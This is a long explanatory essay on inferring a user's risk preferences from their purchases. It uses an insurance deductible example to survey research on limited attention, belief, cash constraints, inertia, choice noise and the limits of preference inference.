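It can still judge how likely the user was to have seen their best option. For five prices in one table, the chance is good. For 200 flights, it may be small. If someone reads only the first ten and the order is unrelated to their preferences, there is a 5% chance that they saw their favourite. *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2023) found that customers of online platforms usually consider only a small subset of the listings, and that models that allowed for this significantly outperformed standard ones on such platforms.

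The gridworld results can't show how often a large set would mislead an assistant, because most trials drew both sets of options at random. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that future tests should use people's actual biases.

Econometricians have also tried the opposite approach, using only options that the person must have considered. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, call these options a sufficient set and build it from observed choices. Someone who buys three brands of cereal over a few months presumably considers all three. Under the choice rule above, the relative probability of two options is exp(β × the difference in their values), whatever else the person considered, so in principle a system can estimate preferences from a few known options and ignore the rest.

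How the system picks those few options matters. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that the method generally needs a correction because options a person buys often are more likely to get into the set. The correction is unnecessary only if there are many past choices and the person's behaviour, the options they consider and the features of those options all stay the same. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in their *Correction*, accept that the original estimator was wrong and repair it with a stricter definition of a sufficient set.

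Weekly groceries may come close to meeting Guevara's conditions, but car insurance doesn't, because people renew it once a year and the price often changes. And if the user has only bought the $500 deductible, the sufficient set contains one option and the method yields no information about their risk preferences.

### How inattention can look like a taste for risk

A traveller who overlooks the cancellation terms of a cheap fare looks, in the booking record, like someone willing to risk losing the money. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) show the same confusion with a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice on the road and therefore drives over patches that an attentive driver would avoid. They fitted a standard model, which assumes that the driver sees everything and must have some reason to drive on ice.

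The model allowed for a liking for ice, random mistakes or impatience, but it still reproduced the driving badly. The original driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver used the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach its destination. In this case, no preference the model allowed could reproduce the effect of the missing attention.

Banerjee and colleagues also inferred what drivers paid attention to from how they drove. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, their method detected a tendency to ignore ice or traffic cones quite well. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that even drivers inclined to ignore them usually paid attention. In more realistic traffic scenes, the method needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver.

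This is encouraging, but Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they already knew what the drivers wanted and inferred only what the drivers noticed. An assistant usually knows neither what a user wants nor what the user noticed. All the behaviour also came from simulations that followed the researchers' own theory of attention, so the results don't show that the method works on people.

The record can also lack something the person saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a doctor's decision may look poor in the data because the doctor knew something nobody recorded. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decision look optimal.

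A builder could run a similar check on the insurance purchase. Suppose the user's other choices all look risk-neutral. Choosing the $500 deductible would then make sense if the $1,000 one wasn't offered, or if its premium was at least $162 instead of $145. Since either change is small, the assistant should suspect a gap in its record before concluding that the user has become cautious, though the check doesn't show which explanation is right.

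### When removing an option changes the choice

Masatlioglu and colleagues found a way to infer from choices alone that someone was considering a particular option. They assume that removing an option a person isn't paying attention to doesn't change which other options the person pays attention to, and they call a pattern of attention that fits this rule an attention filter. For example, someone who looks only at the first page of search results has an attention filter, because removing a result from the second page doesn't change the first.

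Suppose the user buys the $500 deductible one year. The next year the insurer withdraws the $1,000 deductible but keeps every other price the same, and the user switches to the $250 one. If the user hadn't been weighing the $1,000 deductible, removing it wouldn't have changed the options they were weighing, and with the same preferences they would have bought the $500 one again. They switched, so they must have been weighing the $1,000 deductible. Since they bought the $500 deductible while weighing the $1,000 one, they prefer the $500 one.

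That restores the lower limit on r of about 0.00073, but the switch also removes the assistant's upper limit. The user may have overlooked the $250 deductible in the first year or the $500 one in the second. Either explanation fits both choices, so we can't tell from them which of those two deductibles the user prefers.

The method can also correct a misleading pattern in what someone buys. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The shop puts products Y and Z there whenever it has them, and there is no room for X until Y sells out. The shopper therefore never buys X when Y is in stock, and an observer might conclude that they prefer Y to X. When everything is in stock, they buy Z. When Y sells out, X takes its place and they buy X. Their switch from Z to X when Y sold out shows that they had been weighing Y and preferred Z to it. When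 Z sells out as well, another product appears and they buy that, which shows that they preferred X to Z. They therefore prefer X to Y, contrary to the observer's conclusion.

The method's main drawback for an assistant is that it needs inconsistent choices. If the user buys the $500 deductible every year whatever else is offered, they may prefer it to the alternatives, or they may never look at them. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Without some restriction on attention, any pattern of choices fits any preference, because it is always possible that the person considered only the option they chose.

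*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2022) measures how much this matters using data from an earlier experiment. Each subject's choices could in principle reveal their preferences between 45 pairs of options. Under the attention-filter assumption alone, the choices of 63% of subjects revealed no preferences. Freer and Nosratabadi then added the assumption that everyone weighs at least two options before choosing. This revealed at least five preferences for every subject and nine on average, about a third of what full attention would have revealed. Fewer than 1% of the subjects who fitted the original model failed to fit the stricter one.

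The seemingly safe assumption that the user weighed at least two options doesn't help us estimate r from a single insurance purchase. The user might have compared the $500 deductible they chose with the $1,000 one, which would put r above 0.00073, or with the $250 one, which would put it below 0.0045. Every possible value of r satisfies at least one of these conditions, so the assumption rules nothing out. If the insurer had offered only the $500 and $1,000 deductibles, the same assumption would have established the lower limit. Choices from short menus are therefore especially useful to an assistant.

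The attention-filter assumption can also fail when, as Masatlioglu and colleagues note, the menu itself carries information that affects what the person decides to examine. If the insurer emails its customers to say it is withdrawing the $1,000 deductible, a user who had never heard of that option may look at the whole page again and switch. The assistant would wrongly conclude that the user had been weighing the $1,000 deductible.

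An assistant can test which options a user weighed by watching what they choose when the available options change anyway, such as when a flight sells out, and checking whether prices changed at the same time. This is better than hiding options from the user, which might remove the one they wanted.

### What views, sorting and comparisons can show

Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other evidence of attention, such as eye-tracking or the tracking systems of online shops. If an observer already knows that the person weighed an option, they don't need to wait for a change in the choice. But the suggestion comes from a theoretical paper that doesn't measure how well a click or a glance predicts weighing. A builder has to judge each signal by its likely causes:

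| Signal | As evidence that the user weighed the $1,000 deductible |
|---|---|
| It was on the menu, but further down than the user scrolled | Almost none, and probably evidence against |
| It appeared on the screen | Weak, because people skip over much of what a page shows |
| The user sorted by premium | Weak to moderate, because this puts the $145 policy at the top |
| The user opened its details | Moderate, though they may have clicked by accident or closed it at once |
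| The user put it side by side with the $500 deductible | Strong, unless the site set up the comparison itself |
| The user selected it and then switched to $500 | Strong, unless the site had preselected it |

A filter is harder to interpret. A user who asks to see only deductibles of $500 or less has ruled out the $1,000 one, but may have done so before seeing that it would save them $42. The lower limit on r holds only if the user turned down that saving, so the filter alone doesn't establish the limit.

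A signal's strength depends on how often it appears when the user is weighing the option and how often when they aren't. Suppose, with invented figures, that users open the details of 40% of the options they weigh and 2% of those they don't. Opening the details then multiplies the odds that the user weighed the option by 20 (0.40/0.02). Not opening them is weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by about 0.6 (0.60/0.98). If the assistant initially put the probability that the user had weighed the $1,000 deductible at 50%, opening the details would raise it to 95% and not opening them would lower it to 38%.

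The assistant can account for this uncertainty when it infers r, instead of deciding which options count. It calculates the probability of the purchase with and without the $1,000 deductible in the set, then averages the two, weighting each by how likely it is that the user did or didn't consider that deductible. With the earlier figures, the purchase favours caution by 2.4 to 1 if the user opened the details and by 1.2 to 1 if they didn't.

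This average assumes that cautious and risk-neutral users are equally likely to look at the $1,000 deductible. Cautious users may be less likely to, since someone who wants to avoid large bills has less reason to open it. When what people look at depends on what they want, ignoring an option is some evidence about their preferences, but not evidence that they examined its price and turned it down.

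When the assistant does the searching, it has to keep track of which options it left out, since the user can't have turned down a flight it never showed them. The assistant may also end up confirming its own guesses. Once it has decided that a user is cautious, it may show them only flights with long connections, and the user will then book one every time.

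## Separating risk preference from belief, constraint and habit

Even if an assistant knows which deductibles a user considered, it still has to work out why they bought the $500 one. They may be cautious, which is a risk preference. But they may also have bought it because they expect more crashes than the insurer does, couldn't pay a $1,000 repair bill, or renewed last year's policy without reading it.

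### The same purchase with a different belief

The worked example fixed the user's belief about the odds at 5% and attributed everything else to the utility curve. But people also differ in their beliefs about the odds, as Barseghyan and colleagues note in their survey of field estimates.

Suppose instead that the user drives to work on icy roads and thinks the chance of a claim is 10%. The prices stay the same.

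| Deductible | Average cost at 5% | Average cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $195.00 | $245.00 |
| $500 | $212.00 | $237.00 |
| $250 | $255.50 | $268.00 |

At 10% the $500 deductible is the cheapest on average, so a risk-neutral person would buy it. Replacing the odds of 19 in the earlier equations with 9 (90 to 10) moves the limits on r to about −0.00026 and 0.0025, so the range now includes zero and some slightly risk-seeking values.

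Other beliefs give other ranges:

| Chance of a claim, as the user sees it | Values of r that fit the $500 purchase |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 0.0020 to 0.0069 |
| 5% | About 0.00073 to 0.0045 |
| 10% | About −0.00026 to 0.0025 |
| 20% | About −0.0014 to 0.0004 |

The first and last ranges don't overlap. If an assistant uses the insurer's probability because it has no other, its estimate of r depends as much on that assumption as on the purchase.

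The difference also affects what the assistant should do next. If the true chance is 5% and the user thinks it is 10%, giving them a good estimate of the chance could save them $17 a year on average. If they already know the odds and dislike large bills, the $17 pays for protection they want.

### What a third deductible can reveal

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, show that choices among three or more deductibles can in principle separate belief from risk aversion. To show why two are not enough, they imagine a household that has a 5% chance of a claim, pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay at most $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. A risk-neutral household that acts as if the chance were 10% would pay that much, because 10% of $500 is $50. So would a household that uses the correct 5% and has a coefficient of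 absolute risk aversion of r = 0.00222.

The two households differ on the next step, from $500 to $250, for which the risk-neutral household would pay up to $25 and the cautious one only $18.61. The risk-neutral household's higher believed probability of a loss raises the value of every dollar of cover equally, while the cautious household's risk aversion matters most for the largest losses. Once the worst $500 is covered, the cautious household has less reason to pay for more.

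If the insurer charged $22 for the second step, only the risk-neutral household should accept. In practice, people's choices are too erratic for this test to work well. The study estimates that households make random errors in valuing policies, with a scale of about $26 for collision cover, while the two households' valuations differ by only $6.39. With errors that large and only those two deductibles on offer, the risk-neutral household would accept about 53% of the time and the cautious one about 45%, so a purchase would favour the belief explanation by only about 1.2 to 1.

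Economists can average such errors over thousands of households. An assistant has one user, who buys car insurance once a year.

### How people treat small probabilities

The same study measured how far the odds households act on differ from the actual odds. It used the deductibles that 4,170 households chose for collision, home insurance and comprehensive cover, which pays for damage from causes such as theft, fire and hail. These households first bought both car and home insurance from one company in 2005 or 2006. Barseghyan and colleagues predicted each household's chance of a claim from the company's records on more than 400,000 households. They then estimated r together with a distortion function, whose shape they didn't fix in advance. This function converts each predicted probability into the one a household acts on.

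Households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8%, a 5% chance about 11% and a 10% chance about 16%. Without the distortion, the estimate of r was 0.0129. With it, r fell to 0.00064, about a twentieth as much. (Neither figure is directly comparable with the ranges above, because the study used a different utility curve and fitted one value to all households and all three kinds of cover.)

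At a 5% chance of a claim, the two models agree almost perfectly. A household that pays $200 for a $1,000 deductible would pay about $75 more to lower it to $500, whether its caution comes from a high r alone or from a low r and distorted probabilities. At other probabilities they diverge:

| Predicted chance of a claim | Most it would pay, high r alone | Most it would pay, low r and distortion |
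|---|---|---|
| 2% | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $75 | $75 |
| 12.5% | $154 | $114 |

The distortion model fitted the households' choices better. An assistant that learned only r from a typical customer's collision policy would therefore buy that customer less cover against rare events, and more against common ones, than the customer would choose.

The finding about distortion held up when Barseghyan and colleagues changed their other assumptions, but the estimate of r was less stable. When they allowed for unobserved differences between households, the average r rose to about 0.0015. When they used a utility curve that depends on wealth, it fell to around 0.00001. These results suggest that distortion matters a lot in insurance choices, but they don't give a builder a default value of r.

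With the average distortion, our user would treat a 5% chance as an 11% chance, and at those odds even a risk-neutral person would buy the $500 deductible.

The study can't show why households act on the wrong probabilities. They may believe that claims are more common than they are, or they may know the odds and still give unlikely losses extra weight. Clatterbuck and colleagues also say that these two explanations are difficult to separate. The difference matters for advising the user, though not for predicting the next purchase. Extra weight on a bad outcome can be part of someone's risk preference, as in Buchak's theory, and the assistant should then respect it. But the user would probably want a mistaken belief corrected.

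One way to separate risk preference from belief is to show the user a good estimate of the risk and let them choose again. A user who switches to the $1,000 deductible on learning that the chance of a claim is 5% was probably relying on a wrong belief. Keeping the $500 deductible is harder to interpret, because the user may be cautious or may think the estimate doesn't apply to the roads they drive.

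Choices about a second kind of cover can also reveal the problem. In the later study that supplied the prices for our example, Barseghyan and colleagues report that almost 18% chose a $500 deductible for collision and $200 for comprehensive. The average comprehensive premium was $117 for a $500 deductible, $147 for $250 and $155 for $200. If the chance of a comprehensive claim is 2.1%, the average in the 2013 study, a person needs an r of at least about 0.0097 to prefer the $200 deductible. That is over twice the highest r that fits the collision choice at a 5% chance of a claim.

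No single r explains both choices if the user believes those probabilities. But a user with r = 0.002 who put the chance of a comprehensive claim at 11% would make both. Real households faced their own prices, so this example doesn't show that 18% of them overestimated the risk of theft or hail. Still, if an assistant seems to need very different values of r to explain one person's similar purchases, that person's beliefs may be responsible for the difference.

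### Asking what the user expects

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that economists can't learn enough from choices alone when people act on partial information. One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

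Suppose an entirely selfish proposer has $100 to divide. They believe that an offer of $25 has a one in three chance of acceptance and that an offer of $50 is certain to be accepted. Offering $25 would leave them $75 a third of the time, or $25 on average, while an even split would leave them $50 for sure. So they offer half, just as a fair-minded person would. Manski combines two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs to get six types of proposer, four of which offer an even split.

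Economists usually separate risk preference from belief by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds that implausible, because people who try to learn the odds face the same difficulties as researchers, who often fail. A driver who has had one crash in twelve years has little data on their own chance of a claim.

Charles Manski recommends asking people how probable they think events are. Economists have done this in surveys since the early 1990s, for events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. He also suggests letting people answer with a range if they aren't sure of a single number.

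Asking the user for a probability is much easier for an assistant than waiting for a sequence of purchases that reveals it. The stated probability can still differ from what the user believed when they bought the policy, especially if they had never thought about it. The assistant should ask close to the time of the choice and store the answer with the prices, separately from r.

### A user who can't pay the bill

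A shortage of cash can make a risk-neutral person look cautious. Suppose a user thinks the chance of a claim is 5% and has $600 left after paying the premium. They could cover a $500 deductible after a crash, but they would have to borrow to cover a $1,000 deductible, or leave the car at the garage and miss work.

If being short of cash adds $340 or more to the cost of a crash, the $1,000 deductible loses its $17 average advantage, because 5% of $340 is $17. A risk-neutral user would then buy the $500 deductible. An assistant that left out the loan and the missed shifts would conclude that r was above 0.00073.

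The same shortage can also make someone look as if they enjoy risk. A user who thinks the chance of a claim is 10% might choose the $1,000 deductible because they can't afford another $42 for the premium this month. If the assistant is given the user's belief but not their bank balance, it will infer that r is below −0.00026, even though the user may be very worried about a crash.

Having little money is a good reason to be careful, so the assistant gets the right answer for this purchase if it treats the user as cautious. But that may be wrong for the next insurance policy, if the user has built up some savings by then, and for choices where losing doesn't cost much money. For example, a user who can't afford a $1,000 bill may be quite happy to try for a table at a restaurant that takes no reservations.

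If a user buys more protection when their balance is low and less when it is high, a shortage of cash is a likely explanation. A user who keeps paying for protection with plenty of money in the bank is more likely to be cautious. The assistant may not need a full financial history to tell the difference, since it could be enough to know whether the user could have paid $1,000 on the day they bought the policy.

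If the assistant finds that a lender's rule excludes certain deductibles, it should treat them as options the user never had.

### A user who never reconsidered

Suppose the user was risk-neutral when they first bought the policy and the insurer charged $165 for the $1,000 deductible, which made the $500 one slightly cheaper on average. A year later the price of the $1,000 deductible fell to $145, but the user let the policy renew with the $500 deductible. They now pay $17 more than they need to on average and, judged by that year's prices, look risk-averse.

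Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied this kind of inertia among employees of a large firm that made a major change to its health insurance. Such a change is useful to researchers because people who lose their old plan must choose again, while people who can keep a plan may stay in it by doing nothing. Handel found substantial inertia and estimated it alongside risk preferences and health risks, so that reluctance to switch would not be counted as risk aversion.

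*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* uses data on individual customers of California's public insurance exchange and estimates that inertia was equivalent to a cost of 44% of the average premium.

Changing a car insurance deductible is probably easier than changing a health plan, which can mean changing doctors. But even a much smaller switching cost would matter here, since anything over $17 is enough to keep a risk-neutral user in the $500 policy. If the 44% figure did carry over, the switching cost would be about $82 on a $187 premium. The renewal would then set no lower limit on r, and the upper limit would rise from 0.0045 to about 0.0085.

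The best way to avoid mistaking habit for risk preference is to give most weight to active choices, made when the user had to pick something. Barseghyan and colleagues used only each household's first choice of deductible for this reason. An assistant can similarly use the prices from the day the user last made an active choice, and treat later renewals as weak evidence or none. Users usually have to make a fresh choice when they insure a new car, switch insurers, or use an assistant that presents the options without preselecting one.

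### A user who misread the policy

People can also misunderstand an option they have looked at. For example, a user might think that only the $500 policy includes a hire car after a crash, when the $1,000 policy does too. If they value the hire car at $340 or more, they will prefer the $500 deductible even if they are risk-neutral and believe the chance of a claim is 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for the user who would have to borrow.

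In a 2015 study, Handel and the economist Jonathan Kolstad combined data on employees' health plan choices and medical claims with a survey of what the employees knew about their plans. Their measures of missing information helped predict which plan people chose, and including them lowered the estimate of risk aversion. Without the survey, they would have mistaken some of the employees' confusion about the alternative plan for risk aversion.

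The clearest sign of a misunderstanding is a choice that no risk preference can justify. If a user pays $260 extra for a deductible that is only $250 lower, they are worse off whether or not they crash (assuming, as before, at most one claim a year). Their beliefs about the chance of a crash can't explain the choice either, because the cheaper policy is better at every probability. Most misunderstandings are less obvious, though, and the hire car example would look like ordinary caution in the record.

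### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Each rival explanation discussed so far has a check that could reveal it. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can separate preferences from rival explanations without further assumptions.

One model of a person has two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, which is what the person does in every situation. An observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

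Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching more choices would add no information. Every reward function still fits, because for each one there is a possible planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. A person who chooses a $500 deductible could therefore have any risk preference and be very bad at acting on it.

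This problem is harder than the earlier one of the traveller who always books direct flights. Observing that traveller's choice in different circumstances could show whether the reason was caution or hurry. In this case, the observer already knows what the person would do in all circumstances and still cannot tell whether risk preference explains the choices.

One way to choose among explanations that fit the same data is to prefer the simplest, as scientists often do. By that standard, a planner that ignores what a person wants seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

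Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain at least as much information as the policy, which sets a rough minimum length. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person's only desire is to do exactly what they do, and they fulfil it perfectly. Each needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code.

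Observed choices also can't distinguish the correct explanation from one that reverses both what the person wants and how they pursue it. Someone who wants money and pursues it with a few biases behaves exactly like someone who wants to lose money and consistently makes the wrong choices for doing so. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first description, because the second is about as short and only adds two minus signs, one for each reversal.

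The last part of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic account of a person must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, which takes a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

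The proof depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. It also assumes a conjecture that might be false. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what someone wants.

### How much a few assumptions restore

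Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer people's preferences from their choices. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People must already share some that they didn't get from observation, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

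The insurance example already relies on such assumptions, and each one narrows the range of r. Without any, the $500 purchase fits any value of r. If we assume that the user prefers more money to less and chose the deductible they thought best of the five, but assume nothing about how likely they thought a claim was, r must be above about −0.003. If we also know that they put the chance of a claim between 5% and 10%, r lies between about −0.00026 and 0.0045. Fixing that chance at 5% gives the original range.

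Most of the narrowing comes from knowing roughly what the user believed, which the assistant could learn by asking. An answer is also behaviour, so the proof still applies. Asking helps only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they expect, which seems reasonable for someone who wants good insurance advice.

*Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate people's risk preferences from how risky they are to insure, using only their choices from menus of insurance plans. The method doesn't need claims data or assume that people know the true odds. It is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it still assumes that people's choices are sensible attempts to get what they want. But it relies on choices by groups of people across varying plans, which an assistant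 with one user's records doesn't have.

If a system has no way to represent a mistaken belief, an empty bank account or an automatic renewal, it will treat the effects of all three as risk preference. Its builder may not notice that the design makes this assumption.

An assistant can't investigate every purchase this thoroughly, but most of the checks are cheap:

| Rival explanation | Trace in the record | Cheapest check |
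|---|---|---|
| The user expects more claims than the insurer does | Similar purchases need very different values of r | Ask what chance of a claim they expect |
| The user knows the odds but gives rare losses extra weight | They pay well above the average loss, especially for cover against unlikely events | Show a good estimate of the chance and see whether they keep their choice |
| The user is short of cash | Protection rises and falls with their bank balance | Find out whether they could have paid the larger bill that day |
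| A lender or employer set the terms | The user never goes beyond a fixed limit, whatever the price | Read the loan agreement or the employer's policy |
| The user let an old choice renew | The choice stays the same through large price changes | Look up when they last made an active choice, and the prices that day |
| The user misunderstood an option | They turn down an option that is better whatever happens | Ask what they think they would pay, and get, after a crash |

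## Fitting a profile without reading noise as preference

A purchase may not reflect the user's risk preference, even when an assistant has ruled out a mistaken belief, an empty bank account and an automatic renewal, because people don't choose consistently. When experimenters offer people the same risky choice more than once, they give the same answer only about 75% to 85% of the time. Economists call the variation that preferences don't explain "noise".

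Noise doesn't always cancel out. At a 5% chance of a claim, the $1,000 deductible is the only one of the five that suits a risk-neutral person, so a user who picked a deductible at random would look risk-averse four times out of five. Similarly, for lottery experiments, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, cite work by Andersson and colleagues in which people's cognitive ability predicted how erratically they chose but not how much risk they accepted. An analysis that didn't account for the noise could still report a link between ability and risk aversion.

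### What one purchase is worth when people slip

The first calculation in the insurance example assumed that the user made no mistakes, so buying the $500 deductible ruled out every r below about 0.00073 or above 0.0045. The softer choice rule makes better options more likely but not certain, so the probability of choosing that deductible changes gradually with r instead of dropping to zero at those limits. The table uses β = 0.05 per dollar, as before, and assumes that the user considered all five deductibles and put the chance of a claim at 5%.

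| r | Chance of picking the $500 deductible | Odds that the purchase gives in favour of r = 0.002 over this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 29% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 0.0005 | 40% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.002 | 76% | – |
| 0.006 | 16% | 4.8 to 1 |

All four values remain possible, including three that the first calculation excluded. The purchase is modest evidence of moderate caution.

The system's confidence depends heavily on β. If the builder raised β to 0.5, the system would assume that users almost never make a $17 mistake, and the same purchase would favour r = 0.002 over risk neutrality by nearly 5,000 to 1. A single careless click could then determine the user's profile for years. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* estimated errors with a scale of about $26 for collision cover, which corresponds to a β of about 0.04.

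### Where to put the noise

The rule above adds noise to what each policy is worth to the user in dollars. Many economists have added it to expected utility instead. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2015 working paper; 2018 journal article) that this can make the predicted chance of a risky choice rise as people become more risk-averse.

Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. The gamble pays $6.90 on average. They use the utility function

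u(x) = x^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

where a higher ω (omega) means more risk aversion. (Unlike r, ω has no units, so the two aren't comparable.) People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and people above it prefer the $5. With noise on expected utility, the standard formula is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [U(gamble) − U($5)]))

where U is expected utility and a higher λ (lambda) means less noise. The table sets λ to 1 and compares this formula with the remedy that Apesteguia and Ballester propose, which adds the noise to ω.

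| ω | Chance of the gamble, noise on expected utility | Chance of the gamble, noise on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 87% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

When noise is added to expected utility, the chance of gambling falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises back towards 50%, because a high ω brings the utilities of all these amounts closer together. At ω = 5, the expected utilities of the two options differ by only 0.22, which noise of a fixed size easily outweighs.

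A system that fits this model can't tell some very different people apart. Someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have an ω of either 2 or about 0.32. Anyone who always takes the $5 gets an estimate of 0.75, however cautious they are, because the model makes the $5 most likely at that value.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, with both this utility function and the exponential one. Higher payoffs make it worse. In data from an experiment with 253 people, the estimate of average risk aversion was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under theirs. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were further apart, at 1.46 and 1.87.

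The proposed remedy, the random parameter model, assumes that a person's caution, ω, varies around its usual level from one choice to the next. The person picks whichever option is best at their current ω, so they take the gamble when it is below 0.19. This becomes steadily less likely as their usual ω rises.

A random parameter model gives zero probability to any option that is worse than another at every level of risk aversion. If a user pays $260 extra for a deductible that is only $250 lower, no value of the user's risk preference fits that choice. Allowing a small chance of a completely random choice avoids this problem.

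Barseghyan and colleagues avoid the problem differently in the study that supplied the insurance prices. In their model, people choose the best option they consider, and the randomness comes from which options they consider. Only the ranking of the options matters, so it doesn't matter how close the options' utilities are.

### How noisy to assume a user is

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, agree that the danger is real but think the critics ask too much. Suppose two investments have the same worst outcome, but the good outcomes of one vary slightly more. An extremely cautious person, who looks almost entirely at the worst outcome, will hardly care which they get, while a moderately cautious person will care more. A model can then reasonably predict that the extremely cautious person chooses nearly at random, and the builder should look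 for a better pair of options to test that person.

They also show that some widely used models are safe, including the one in the insurance example. With an exponential utility function and noise added to dollar values, the chance of picking the lower of two deductibles always rises with r. Adding the same noise to raw exponential utility would cause trouble because the factor exp(−rW), where W is the user's wealth, would no longer drop out of the comparison. For a user with $10,000 and r = 0.002, that factor is about two billionths, so with λ at 1 the model would predict a random choice between any two deductibles.

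Keffert and Schweizer then re-estimated individual risk aversion from the experiment Apesteguia and Ballester had used. When they assumed everyone was equally noisy, the standard model compressed the estimates into a narrow range. When they let the noise differ between people, its estimates mostly agreed with those of the random parameter model.

The noise may also need to differ between kinds of choice. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, argue that the distortion arises only under restrictive assumptions about the noise, and that estimating the noise's size together with risk aversion usually removes it. But their simulations show that estimates can go wrong if a model imposes one size of error on tasks with different effective scales. An assistant has the same difficulty if it learns from both insurance choices and restaurant bookings, since a $20 mistake is easy to make on a year's premium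 and hard to make on lunch.

A high noise estimate may come from a poorly fitting model rather than a careless user. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi studied investment choices from four experiments and found that estimated noise partly reflects sensible, consistent behaviour that the model can't represent. In a held-out sample, people's inconsistency alone explained 33% of the variation in estimated noise. Adding a measure of how badly the model fitted their preferences raised that to 82%. A user who shows the Allais pattern every time would appear noisy under any model built on expected utility. If the noise estimate is high, the builder should try another model before deciding that the user's choices are unreliable.

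### How far to trust a few choices

Suppose an assistant scores each choice for caution, and the average user's true score is 5. True scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 4 across users. The scores of a single user's choices vary around that user's true score, with a variance of 16. A new user's first choice scores 8.

An unusually high score is often partly luck, so the best estimate lies between the user's score and the population average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage:

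estimate = 5 + k × (8 − 5), where k = 4 / (4 + 16/n)

Here n is the number of choices. With one choice, k is 4/20, or 0.2, and the estimate is 5.6. If the user's average is still 8 after four choices, k is 4/8, or 0.5, and the estimate is 6.5.

| Choices averaging 8 | Estimate | Chance that the user is more cautious than average | Mean squared error of the raw average | Mean squared error with shrinkage |
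|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 63% | 16 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 86% | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 7.4 | Over 99% | 1 | 0.8 |

(The percentages assume that true scores and noise both follow bell curves.)

An assistant that ignored everyone's choices and gave each user a 5 would have a mean squared error of 4. Using a single choice as the estimate raises the error to 16. Averaging four choices brings it back to 4, the same as ignoring the choices.

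Shrinkage works best for users close to the average. A user whose true score is 9 would get an average estimate of only 5.8 after one choice and 7 after four. An assistant that acts on these estimates will therefore tend at first to take too much risk for its most cautious users.

The formula also assumes that errors in different choices are unrelated. Four automatic renewals of one policy repeat any error in the first purchase, so they should count as one choice.

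A builder can't get the population average or the variance between users from one person's record. *Application*, a textbook chapter on estimating risk preferences, describes how experimental economists moved from fitting each participant separately to fitting them together in one model whose parameters vary between people. An assistant that keeps all its data on the user's device would need to get these figures from elsewhere, such as a published study of similar choices.

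### Why a longer log may not help

A flexible model can find patterns in noise, which is known as overfitting. Suppose a user has booked eight flights, some refundable and some not. A system checks 100 yes-or-no facts about each booking, such as whether it was raining or whether the user had a meeting that day. If the facts are all irrelevant, unrelated to one another and equally likely to be true or false, each has a 2 in 256 chance of perfectly separating the refundable bookings from the others. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 54%. The system would then have a rule that fits all eight bookings but predicts the ninth no better than a coin flip.

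Profiles written in words can overfit too, because a language model can nearly always think of a personality that would explain three purchases.

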